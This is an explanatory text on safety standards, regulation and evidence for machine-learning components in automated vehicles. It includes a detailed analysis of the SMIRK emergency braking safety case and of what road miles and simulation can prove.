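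ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic equipment. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Together the ratings give an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D. Level D requires the strictest development and testing methods. Hazards rated below A need only normal quality management.

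Adding three scores reproduces the standard's table of levels. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 (easy to control) to 3 (hard or impossible). A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Suppose a fault could make a car drift out of its motorway lane, with a severity of 3 and an exposure of 4. If an attentive driver could normally steer back, controllability is 2 and the level is C. A driverless taxi has nobody to steer back, so controllability is 3 and the level rises to D.

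ISO 26262 gives developers less choice over evidence than the later standards do, because it lists methods for each safety integrity level and sets numerical targets for hardware failures. It also requires the car to monitor itself while driving, so that it can detect a dangerous fault and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. But a monitor that detects a crashed computer will not detect that a neural network has missed a pedestrian while running without faults.

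### What engineers found missing in 2018

In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reported that the standard fitted neural networks badly. They held six workshops with the Swedish car industry, reviewed 64 papers and surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems. Of those surveyed, 29 agreed that their organisations found machine learning particularly hard to verify and validate, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own network. Only 20 respondents worked mainly on cars, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning.

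The workshop questions are more informative than the percentages. The engineers did not know what full test coverage means for a network, or which accuracy measures belong in its specification. They also asked whether they could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure. At level D, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A detector running at 10 frames a second would process 3.6 trillion frames in that time, far too many to test. The analogy is also poor because hardware parts fail at random, while a network normally repeats its mistake on the same input.

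In the papers, researchers mostly proposed mathematical proofs, control theory or probabilistic methods as remedies, whereas the engineers surveyed considered simulated tests the most promising. None of the proposed solutions covered how to specify requirements for a learned component or how to integrate it into the rest of the car.

The workshops favoured a safety cage that would detect unfamiliar inputs and switch to a simple "safe track" without machine learning. According to an earlier proposal that Borg and colleagues discuss, developers could then build the complex driving function under normal quality management and hold only the simple cage to a high integrity level. They would not have to certify the network, but the cage would have to catch the network's dangerous errors. Borg and colleagues believed novelty detection was ready for this use, but later tests, including those of Henriksson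 and colleagues on American street images, contradict this.

Borg and colleagues also concluded that the industry needed new standards because small changes to ISO 26262 would not be enough, and several new standards have appeared since.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO issued a preliminary version of ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups.

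In each round of analysis, developers describe what the system should do and where its limits are, identify possible hazards, and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for design weaknesses and for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in which a weakness leads to a hazard. In Waymo's flood recall, the weakness was a tendency to slow without stopping, and the triggering condition was deep water on a higher-speed road.

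If the risk is too high, the developers change the design or restrict the operational design domain (ODD), as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from roads likely to flood. They retest the known scenarios and search for unknown ones by driving in varied conditions and running simulations. If they judge the remaining risk acceptable, they release the system. They monitor it in use and repeat the process if they find a new triggering condition.

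The standard does not prescribe a particular way to reduce a risk, though a monitor in the car is one option. Developers also set their own acceptance criterion, such as fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause, and justify how much testing is enough to show that they meet it. This amount is hardest to justify for unknown hazards, because a search that finds nothing new could mean either that few hazards remain or that the search was poor. For example, a million simulated motorway trips will not reveal that a car overtakes police vehicles holding back traffic if the simulation includes no such vehicles.

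ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ISO standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers much of what the Swedish engineers had found missing, including how to derive requirements for a learned component, manage its data, analyse its errors and argue that it is safe. Under this document, monitors are one of the safeguards a design can include, and developers are expected to keep checking the component after release. Developers still choose the measures and thresholds, and have to justify them. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years.

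UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists common mistakes and the subjects that a case must address, including how the vehicle detects that it has left its ODD. It also requires an independent assessor to review the case. The standard calls for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements taken while the vehicles are in use that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For example, if a company claims that its cars wait for school buses, every car that passes a bus with active signals counts against the claim. UL 4600 sets no limit on such events or on injuries, so the developer has to propose limits and defend them.

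### One requirement through the six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) covers a single learned component. Developers build the component and its safety case together in six stages, each with a reusable argument pattern. If they find a problem at one stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

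A hypothetical requirement illustrates how the stages connect. It applies on streets with a 25 mph limit, where a car must stop for anyone who steps onto a crossing, including a woman pushing a pram.

*Scoping* determines how much of this depends on the learned component. The car needs 26 metres to stop from 25 mph on a slippery road, so the engineers require the detector to report the woman before the car is that close to her. The planner and brakes must then stop the car.

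At the *requirements* stage, engineers set a measurable target for the detector. If it can first detect a pedestrian at 35 metres, the car travels 9 metres before it has to brake, which takes 0.8 seconds, or eight frames. The tracking software needs three detections to confirm an object, so the engineers require at least three in those eight frames on 99.9% of approaches. They require the same in rain, at dusk, and for people with prams or wheelchairs.

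The *data* stage specifies what the images must contain and separates the training images from the test images. Even if the detector never fails, showing a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent approaches. To show the same rate for prams alone, the developers need about 3,000 approaches to people with prams, which are much harder to collect.

During *learning*, the developers train the network, choose a confidence threshold that balances missed people against false alarms, and record their reasons.

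For *verification*, engineers test the network on images that its developers have not used. Suppose the network fails on 12 of 4,000 approaches, a success rate of 99.7%, and nine of the failures involve prams. The team could collect more pictures of prams and retrain the network. It could also go back to the first stage and have the car approach crossings at 20 mph. The stopping distance on a slippery road would then be 18 metres, and the detector would have 19 frames instead of eight.

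In the *Deployment* stage, engineers put the network into the car, check that it still meets the requirement with the real cameras and computer, and plan how the rest of the system will handle its errors. AMLAS calls for monitoring while driving at this stage because the earlier results rest on assumptions about the road and the vehicle. One assumption here is that the car can slow at 3 metres per second squared. It cannot do so on ice, so it may hit the woman even if the detector meets its requirement.

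The first two stages fill the gaps in requirements and integration that Borg and colleagues found. The developers still have to argue that 99.9% is high enough and that the list of conditions is complete, because AMLAS does not determine either.

The original method is for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to networks that learn by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle, and spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones.

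### The law in December 2026

Most of these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The rules in this table are law, or will be once they take effect.

| Rules | Status |
|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted on 24 June 2026; each country decides whether to put it into its own law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force; late January 2027 at the earliest |
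| EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since September 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed in May 2024; in 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 |
| California's autonomous vehicle regulations | Adopted on 28 April 2026; some provisions took effect at once and others later |
| China's standard GB 44721-2026 | Published on 30 July 2026, mandatory from 1 July 2027 |

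The two UN texts have the same technical content but work differently. Countries that accept the global regulation can write it into their own systems, including the American one, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A country that cannot adopt it has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley Austin writes that the United States "almost certainly will not" turn the text into regulations, but that the text may still influence American regulators (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

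Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and they recognise each other's approvals. The UN's vehicle forum voted for both texts in June. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. Some reports in the summer treated it as final because of the June vote.

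The EU already approves driverless vehicles for fixed areas, fixed routes and automated parking, but normally limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds the safety tests needed to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

China's mandatory standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024 and covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems except automatic parking, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a Chinese delegate told the UN working group that the country's rules build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

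### Recognising limits and reaching a safe stop

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must describe the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), including its roads, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic. The vehicle must handle the edges of this domain safely and stop where necessary. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to explain how the design keeps the vehicle safe outside its ODD. The 2026 amendment allows a parking car that seems to have left its ODD only because of a brief positioning error to continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

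The British Act requires each authorisation to state where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself. California's 2018 rules required companies to certify that a driverless car could not drive itself outside its declared ODD, and the state's announcement of the new rules lists no change to this. Given its origin, China's standard probably resembles the UN text on this point.

These duties help only with limits that somebody has listed, and a truck carrying traffic lights is unlikely to be among them. For unlisted cases, the draft UN text that Sidley analysed has a general rule that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving. The draft sets no detection rate or maximum delay, so an authority has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

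The rules on stopping are more concrete. In the EU, once a vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition, an on-board or remote operator may request that it move to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco moved off without a request and reached about twice that speed.

The UN texts call the stopped state a *mitigated* risk condition. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security software supplier AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle that relies on a person to take over must reach this state by itself if nobody responds. The draft of China's standard had a similar rule for Level 3 cars, according to Global China EV's *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*. The British Act also requires a car to deal safely with a user who does not take over when asked. California's 2018 rules required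 driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition after a failure.

### Who checks the safety case

Approval under the UN rules centres on the safety case. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system for as long as the vehicles are in use. Test environments, including simulations, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Japan's delegate explained that the rules rely more on this evidence and on monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks.

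That approach suits learned components, because developers can train a network to pass any fixed set of tests. But the result then depends on how well someone examines the argument. The UN draft's benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", which Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, considers insufficient without objective criteria. It also warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" under American self-certification. A UN guidance document is meant to make authorities interpret the rules the same way. It was still a draft before a meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

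The EU's 2022 regulation requires the manufacturer to state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk and to support this with documents and test results, which the approval authority assesses. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Overall risk is easier to measure than the skill of a hypothetical careful driver, but because it is an average, a vehicle could meet this standard and still handle floods or closed lanes poorly.

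Chinese manufacturers must submit documents on how the system works, its risks and the measures taken against them. A 17-page appendix explains how to compile these documents, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. The draft standard also required a structured safety case and simulation, test-track and road tests. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves the detailed evidence requirements to later regulations.

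California requires both a safety case and a minimum number of test miles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial use. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. Waymo's cars had driven 4,000 times the 50,000-mile minimum by August 2026 and were still entering closed freeway lanes that autumn, so testing for the minimum distance can reveal only common problems. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

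### Reporting after release

The draft UN rules that Consumer Reports reviewed require manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical events, report other significant events within a short period, and send regular reports on wider trends. Reportable events include a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place, or came into conflict with other traffic on the way (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Manufacturers therefore might not have to report a car that stopped as designed in front of an ambulance. The UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029, which could close this gap.

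California's new rules come closer to doing so by requiring companies to report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, along with miles driven. Regulators can then calculate how often cars get stuck, which they could not do from news reports of blocked streets. Consumer Reports wants federal reports to go further and include whether the car had left its ODD, started a safe stop or used remote assistance.

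The EU also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety data to the authorities. The British Act makes it an offence to withhold important safety information or give false information, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. China's regulators will supervise approved models for as long as they are in use.

California has gone furthest in regulating whole fleets. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. That should help at a fire or a shooting if the cars can still drive and have a connection. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can also limit a fleet's size, locations and speed, or the weather it drives in, without suspending the whole service.

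## A complete safety case worked through: the SMIRK emergency braking system

Safety cases for real cars usually contain trade secrets, so outsiders can seldom follow one from its requirements to its test results. They can with SMIRK, an emergency braking system that Swedish companies and researchers built to avoid hitting pedestrians in a driving simulator. In 2022 they published its code and its safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes how they applied all six stages of AMLAS, the University of York's method. The neural network is now old, but the published results are detailed enough to reveal a problem that the paper does not discuss.

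The safety case covers only the learned component that recognises pedestrians. RISE, the Swedish research institute that led the project, assumes that the rest of the development met ISO 26262. It also warns that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### A road with one pedestrian

The team chose a very small operational design domain (ODD) so they could finish a safety case for it. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road between green fields. The lane markings are clear, the sun is overhead, the sensors are clean and there is no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, so SMIRK's requirements do not cover someone lying on the road, as the woman in front of the Cruise car was.

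SMIRK is a Level 1 system. It only brakes, and a human driver does everything else.

### Why "unfamiliar" means "do not brake"

The team identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who may die, although the driver can still brake. The second is that SMIRK brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. On a real road, the main danger is a collision from behind. SMIRK's ODD has no other traffic, so this cannot happen there, but any practical version would have to deal with it.

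SMIRK therefore brakes only if an object passes several checks. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, which is 78 metres at 70 km/h, the software passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. The detector is YOLOv5, a predecessor of the YOLOv8 network that Zimmermann and colleagues monitored. If it finds a pedestrian, a safety cage checks the result. An autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image around the detector's box, and the cage rejects the object if the reconstruction error is above 0.004. A set of rules then rejects physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full force.

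An alarm from the autoencoder prevents braking and leaves the driver in control, whereas an alarm in a driverless taxi would normally make it slow down or stop. A false alarm about a real person therefore becomes a missed detection. The cage also continues to treat a rejected object as an anomaly whatever later images contain, so one wrongly rejected image early in an encounter can rule out braking for the rest of it.

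This design depends on the driver noticing the pedestrian. An attentive driver who has not braked four seconds before a collision may still do so. But emergency braking is most useful when the driver is looking elsewhere, which is also when the argument that the driver can still brake is weakest.

### Eight figures and five shapes

All the images come from the simulator, whose catalogue limited the team to eight human figures. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios, which vary its speed, direction and distance from the car. Five grey geometric shapes represent unfamiliar objects, and each appears in 20 scenarios. The team divided the figures and shapes among three separate sets.

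| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is a stricter test than dividing the images at random, because the detector has to recognise people it has never seen. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the verification tests. Although the 208,884 verification images cover many distances and angles, they show only three different people, so they include very little of the variation in human appearance.

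### The limit of 0.1% false positives

One requirement allows at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres. A predicted box counts as a false positive if its overlap with a real pedestrian, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is below 0.5. The team took the idea for this limit from earlier research and did not derive it from an acceptable number of ghost brakings. At 10 images a second, the limit would allow one false positive every 100 seconds if the detector ran continuously, but it runs only when the radar detects an object on a collision course.

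The developers set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave a false positive rate of 0.1% on development images held out from training. The rate was 0.42% on the internal test data (444 false positives in 105,588 images) and 0.21% on the verification data (330 in 158,066), so the detector alone failed the requirement on both datasets. Adding the safety cage reduced the rate to 0.012% on the internal test data and 0.015% on the verification data.

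The rate per image depends heavily on how many shapes the data contains. Subtracting the results for people from the totals leaves about 1,000 images of shapes in each test set. The detector mistook shapes for people 688 times in the internal test and 456 times in verification. These errors look rare only because the verification data contains about 200 images of people for every image of a shape. If that data had contained a third as many shapes, the same detector would have met the 0.1% limit on its own.

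The same figures are the best evidence that the system needs the cage. The detector can mistake a pyramid for a person, and the cage rejected every shape in both test sets.

### What the cage cost

On the internal test data, the safety cage removed 431 false positives within 80 metres and added only 20 missed detections. A more serious drawback appeared on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the cage |
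|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The rate of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose to about 18 times its earlier level but stayed under the limit, so the team concluded that SMIRK had met its requirements. However, the written requirement and the test report have different limits for sequences. Under the requirement, the detector must miss the pedestrian in no more than one image out of five in 99% of sequences, so 1% may be worse. In the test report, 3% may be worse. With the cage, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, so SMIRK passed the test but did not meet the requirement as written. One of the two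 numbers may be a mistake, but a safety case should state which one applies.

The added misses were also concentrated on one pedestrian figure. The paper reports results separately for men, women and children, and the verification data has only one figure in each group.

| Figure | Images missed by the detector alone | Images missed with the cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
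| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The detector recognised the construction worker very well, but the cage then rejected him in more than 2,500 images, which account for 92% of the misses it added. Most likely, the autoencoder had learned to rebuild three people in casual or office clothes and could not rebuild a man dressed for construction work. This is an inference from the tables and the data split, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* does not discuss the increase in misses.

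Other evidence supports the inference. All the figures followed the same 616 scenarios, so differences in speed, angle or distance cannot explain the result. His sex is also an unlikely cause, because the number of misses for the man in the internal test rose only from 99 to 109. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres, where a figure covers more pixels and its clothing is easier to see.

The misses probably also put the construction worker above the 7% limit. The verification data has roughly 29,000 images of him within 50 metres, and the cage wrongly rejected between 8% and 9% of them. The team checked the limits separately for children, whom the paper calls the "most troublesome slice". Most of SMIRK's misses of the boy happened when he was more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements, and within 50 metres it missed him in only 0.81% of images. SMIRK would apparently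 have failed the same check for the construction worker, and also the requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

The team's categories made the problem easy to overlook. The team had compared the mix of men, women and children with Swedish accident statistics to make the data fair by sex and age. They had no category for clothing, so a problem with work clothes appeared only as a high number for men. Road workers are also among the pedestrians a car is most likely to meet on an open road.

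The cage also raised the miss rate for pedestrians whose boxes touched the edge of the image, from 16% with the detector alone to 22%. The 1,031 images of such pedestrians are too few to affect the average much, but they include people who are just stepping into view.

### Whether the trade was worth it

Within 80 metres, the cage removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 missed detections, or about nine for each false positive removed. On these images, the cage reduces total harm only if a false positive is more than nine times as harmful as a missed pedestrian. Few people would accept that weighting if each error led to a wrong decision about braking.

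The ratio would be different on a real road, where a radar also picks up signs, bins and animals. The test data contains very few objects other than people. If most of the objects on a collision course were not people, the cage would prevent far more ghost braking for each person it rejected. To settle the question, developers would need to know how often the car meets each kind of object, which SMIRK's data was not meant to show.

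Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, simulated a braking system that treats alarms in the opposite way. Their car brakes if either the object detector finds an obstacle or the monitor finds the image unfamiliar. They gave a missed hazard a severity of 3, because it could lead to a head-on collision, and a needless stop a severity of 1, because another vehicle could hit the car from behind. The total risk is then:

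R = 3 · P(missed hazard) + 1 · P(needless stop)

The unfamiliar images in the test were city scenes with heavy artificial rain. The lowest risk achieved with the detector alone was 0.634, and adding the monitor reduced it to 0.210. The paper calls this a 42.3% reduction, which is the absolute difference between the two values. Relative to the detector alone, the risk fell by about two-thirds. Most of the remaining risk came from needless stops, as expected for a car that brakes for unfamiliar images. These stops would make the car hard to use in a rainstorm.

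Yuhas and Easwaran also had to fit both networks onto one small computer. Larger images made the detector more accurate but slower, so it missed more deadlines. The best combined design used smaller images for the detector than the best design without a monitor. When they required five decisions a second instead of four, no design met their limits. They conclude that developers should design the monitor and the detector together, because a monitor added separately can increase the risk. SMIRK's results with the construction worker illustrate how a monitor can do this even when computing time is not the problem.

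### Staged encounters in the simulator

The team then tested the whole braking system in the simulator. They varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and starting point, along with the distance and the speed of the car. This gave 2,430 combinations, from which they selected 25 scenarios that together included every pair of values at least once. They chose another 13 scenarios with shapes in the same way, and repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

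SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking slowed the car from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. In the other, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car hit her at almost full speed. Both still counted as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. SMIRK did not brake for any of the shapes.

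The collision at 58 km/h needs more explanation. A car that braked hard from 20 metres away should have lost much of its speed, so the brakes probably came on very late. The recorded delay was zero, but the team measured it from when the radar software reported an imminent collision, so it would not show whether that report was late.

The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time without a collision. This is weak evidence that the cage handles him well. Even if each test had a 9% chance of failing, SMIRK would pass all four about 69% of the time. The other tests can't make up for having so few with him, because they involve different figures.

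### The cut-off at 10 metres and other lessons

The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, which the team attributes to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared cut-offs at 10, 20 and 30 metres and decided to switch off the novelty check for objects less than 10 metres away. Within that distance, the autoencoder cannot reject a shape that the detector mistakes for a person. A longer cut-off would have made the remaining checks more accurate, and the autoencoder might have rejected the construction worker less often, but the cage would have been active over a shorter distance.

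The team tried several ways of choosing which pixels to give the autoencoder. Given the whole image, the autoencoder could detect nightfall or thick fog, but a small shape changed the reconstruction error too little to stand out from the background. The team then tried a square around the centre of the detector's bounding box and the full box with grey padding, but stretching the box's contents to a standard shape worked best. A vehicle that needs to detect both fog and strange objects may therefore need two monitors.

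The simulator also limited what the detector could learn about objects other than people. A simulated scene contains only what the developers put there, whereas real photographs include unplanned objects such as bins, trees and animals. The team had to add cylinders to the training images before the detector could distinguish people from shapes. They do not settle how to specify which other objects such data should include. The radar was also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

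The term "false positive" caused confusion within the project. If the detector finds a child but draws the box too small, the test counts a false positive, although braking would be correct. The team therefore used "ghost braking" only for wrong decisions by the whole system, and recommends training everyone on a project to understand the difference. They also warn that choosing a formula to select the best version of a network involves decisions about safety. They used a single measure of average precision because it was easy to explain. A formula could also reward equal performance across groups of people, but the team would first have to decide which groups matter.

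### Later work

Researchers have continued to use SMIRK. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites it when discussing safety cases for networks that map images and language to driving actions. In *PCICF* (2025), Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues argue that the original data does not represent inner-city junctions well enough, because it never shows more than one pedestrian. They added 104 sequences in which up to three people cross from either side or from both. They wanted to recognise and classify crossings in real video, not to repeat the safety case.

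AI Sweden's dataset page, *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, describes the safety case as "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals". The paper claims only that the evidence is sufficient for the ODD. Even this claim is doubtful for the construction worker, who falls within the ODD because the team listed male road workers among its pedestrians.

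## What road miles, scenario tests and simulation can show

The evidence for SMIRK came from a simulator with eight human figures. A company with cars on public roads can also count miles and crashes. How much those miles prove depends on how rare the failure is and on whether the software and the roads have stayed the same.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of λ per mile and each failure is independent of the others. The probability of driving N miles without a failure is

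P(no failure) = e^(−λN)

The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λN) equal to 0.05 gives λN = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so

λ ≤ 3/N

Engineers use the *rule of three* to set an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures: a million miles without one supports a limit of three failures per million miles, but no lower.

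In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied an equivalent formula to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover in 12.5 years. This is a minimum because it assumes no deaths during the test. One death would change the bound from 3/N to 4.74/N and raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

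Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles before release to prove safety with respect to deaths. At the time, the Google fleet that later became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million fatality-free miles often cited as the distance needed to show statistically that autonomous vehicles have a fatality rate no higher than human drivers. The similarity has no statistical meaning, because Waymo's miles include fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, and the software changed many times over that distance.

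### After an update or a move to a new city

The formula treats all N miles as trials of one system in one environment. Lorenzo Strigini says the whole inference depends on this assumption of "invariance" in both the system and its use (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion).

Strictly speaking, an update resets N to zero. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports that Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo drove roughly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If a release stayed in use for six weeks and nobody died, its 24 million miles would support an upper limit of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate. No company could show much about deaths if it restarted the count with each release.

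Developers need evidence of what changed in a new release, and tests aimed at those changes, before they count old miles towards it. Discarding all the old miles would be too harsh for most updates, because a new release usually shares most of its behaviour with the last one. But engineers can't assume that a small change has small effects, as Waymo's school-bus failures after its August 2025 release showed.

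Expanding the operating area has a similar effect. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million failure-free miles in its old cities and 2 million in a new one. The upper limits on the failure rate are then 3 per 100 million miles in the old cities and 150 in the new one. If a tenth of future driving is in the new city, the average limit weighted by miles is about 18, six times the old figure. Pooling all 102 million miles would hide this increase, because it would give a limit of about 3.

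### Building a set of scenarios

Most miles contain nothing difficult, so developers also test vehicles in chosen situations. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard, describes this as a search for risk factors and the critical scenarios they lead to. Engineers collect scenarios from crash records, recordings of ordinary driving, traffic law and hazard analysis.

A scenario starts as a description, such as "a pedestrian steps off the kerb from behind a parked van". Engineers then define a range for each of its parameters, including the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the gap to the van, the light and the road surface. Choosing one value for each parameter produces a test that software can run.

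The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations. Testing every *pair* of values at least once, as the SMIRK team did, can take little more than 100 tests. This is a sensible compromise when one or two conditions cause most failures, but it can miss a failure that needs rain, low sun and a dark coat together.

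*Coverage* is the share of items on a list that the tests have reached. The list may contain parameter combinations, conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) or types of past crash. A developer can cover 100% of the list and still miss a hazard that nobody put on it. The Cruise car dragged a woman because a misjudged impact coincided with a mislabelled lane on the map. A pairwise test would have included that combination only if engineers had chosen "person under the front of the car" and "wrong lane edge" as parameters.

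Crash records supply test scenarios that arose on real roads and were not devised by the developer. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each human driver. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because many crashes of the first kind involve a speeding or drunk driver, and the software can avoid those just by driving normally.

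### Sampling rare events more often

A set of hard scenarios shows how a car can fail, but its failure rate there is far higher than on the road. To recover the real rate, engineers use *importance sampling*. They draw dangerous situations more often than these occur and then give each result a weight:

weight = (real frequency of the situation) / (frequency in the test)

Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one of every 10,000 encounters. Engineers simulate 10,000 encounters and make half of them hard-braking ones. To correct for the higher frequency, they give each hard-braking encounter a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of them end in a collision and no ordinary encounter does, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one collision per million encounters. With hard braking at its natural frequency, engineers would need about 50 million runs to produce 50 collisions.

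The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Each ordinary encounter has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected collision among them would multiply the estimate by about 200. If hard braking is three times as common as the engineers believed, the true rate is three times the estimate. A situation the test never samples adds nothing to the estimate, however deadly it is.

### What simulation adds, and whether to believe it

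In simulation, engineers can repeat a near miss thousands of times, change one detail and let the car crash. The simplest method replays a recorded drive with new software, which works as long as the new software behaves like the old. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the recorded vehicle behind may drive straight through it, because recorded traffic cannot react. More advanced simulators therefore use models of other road users that respond to the car.

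In a generated world, a neural network trained on driving recordings produces new camera or lidar data as the car moves, so engineers can add snow to a recorded street or put an animal on it. But because the network learned from those recordings, it is likely to be most accurate for ordinary traffic and least accurate for the rare scenes it is mainly used to create. For example, a generated flood may look convincing but reflect lidar pulses incorrectly.

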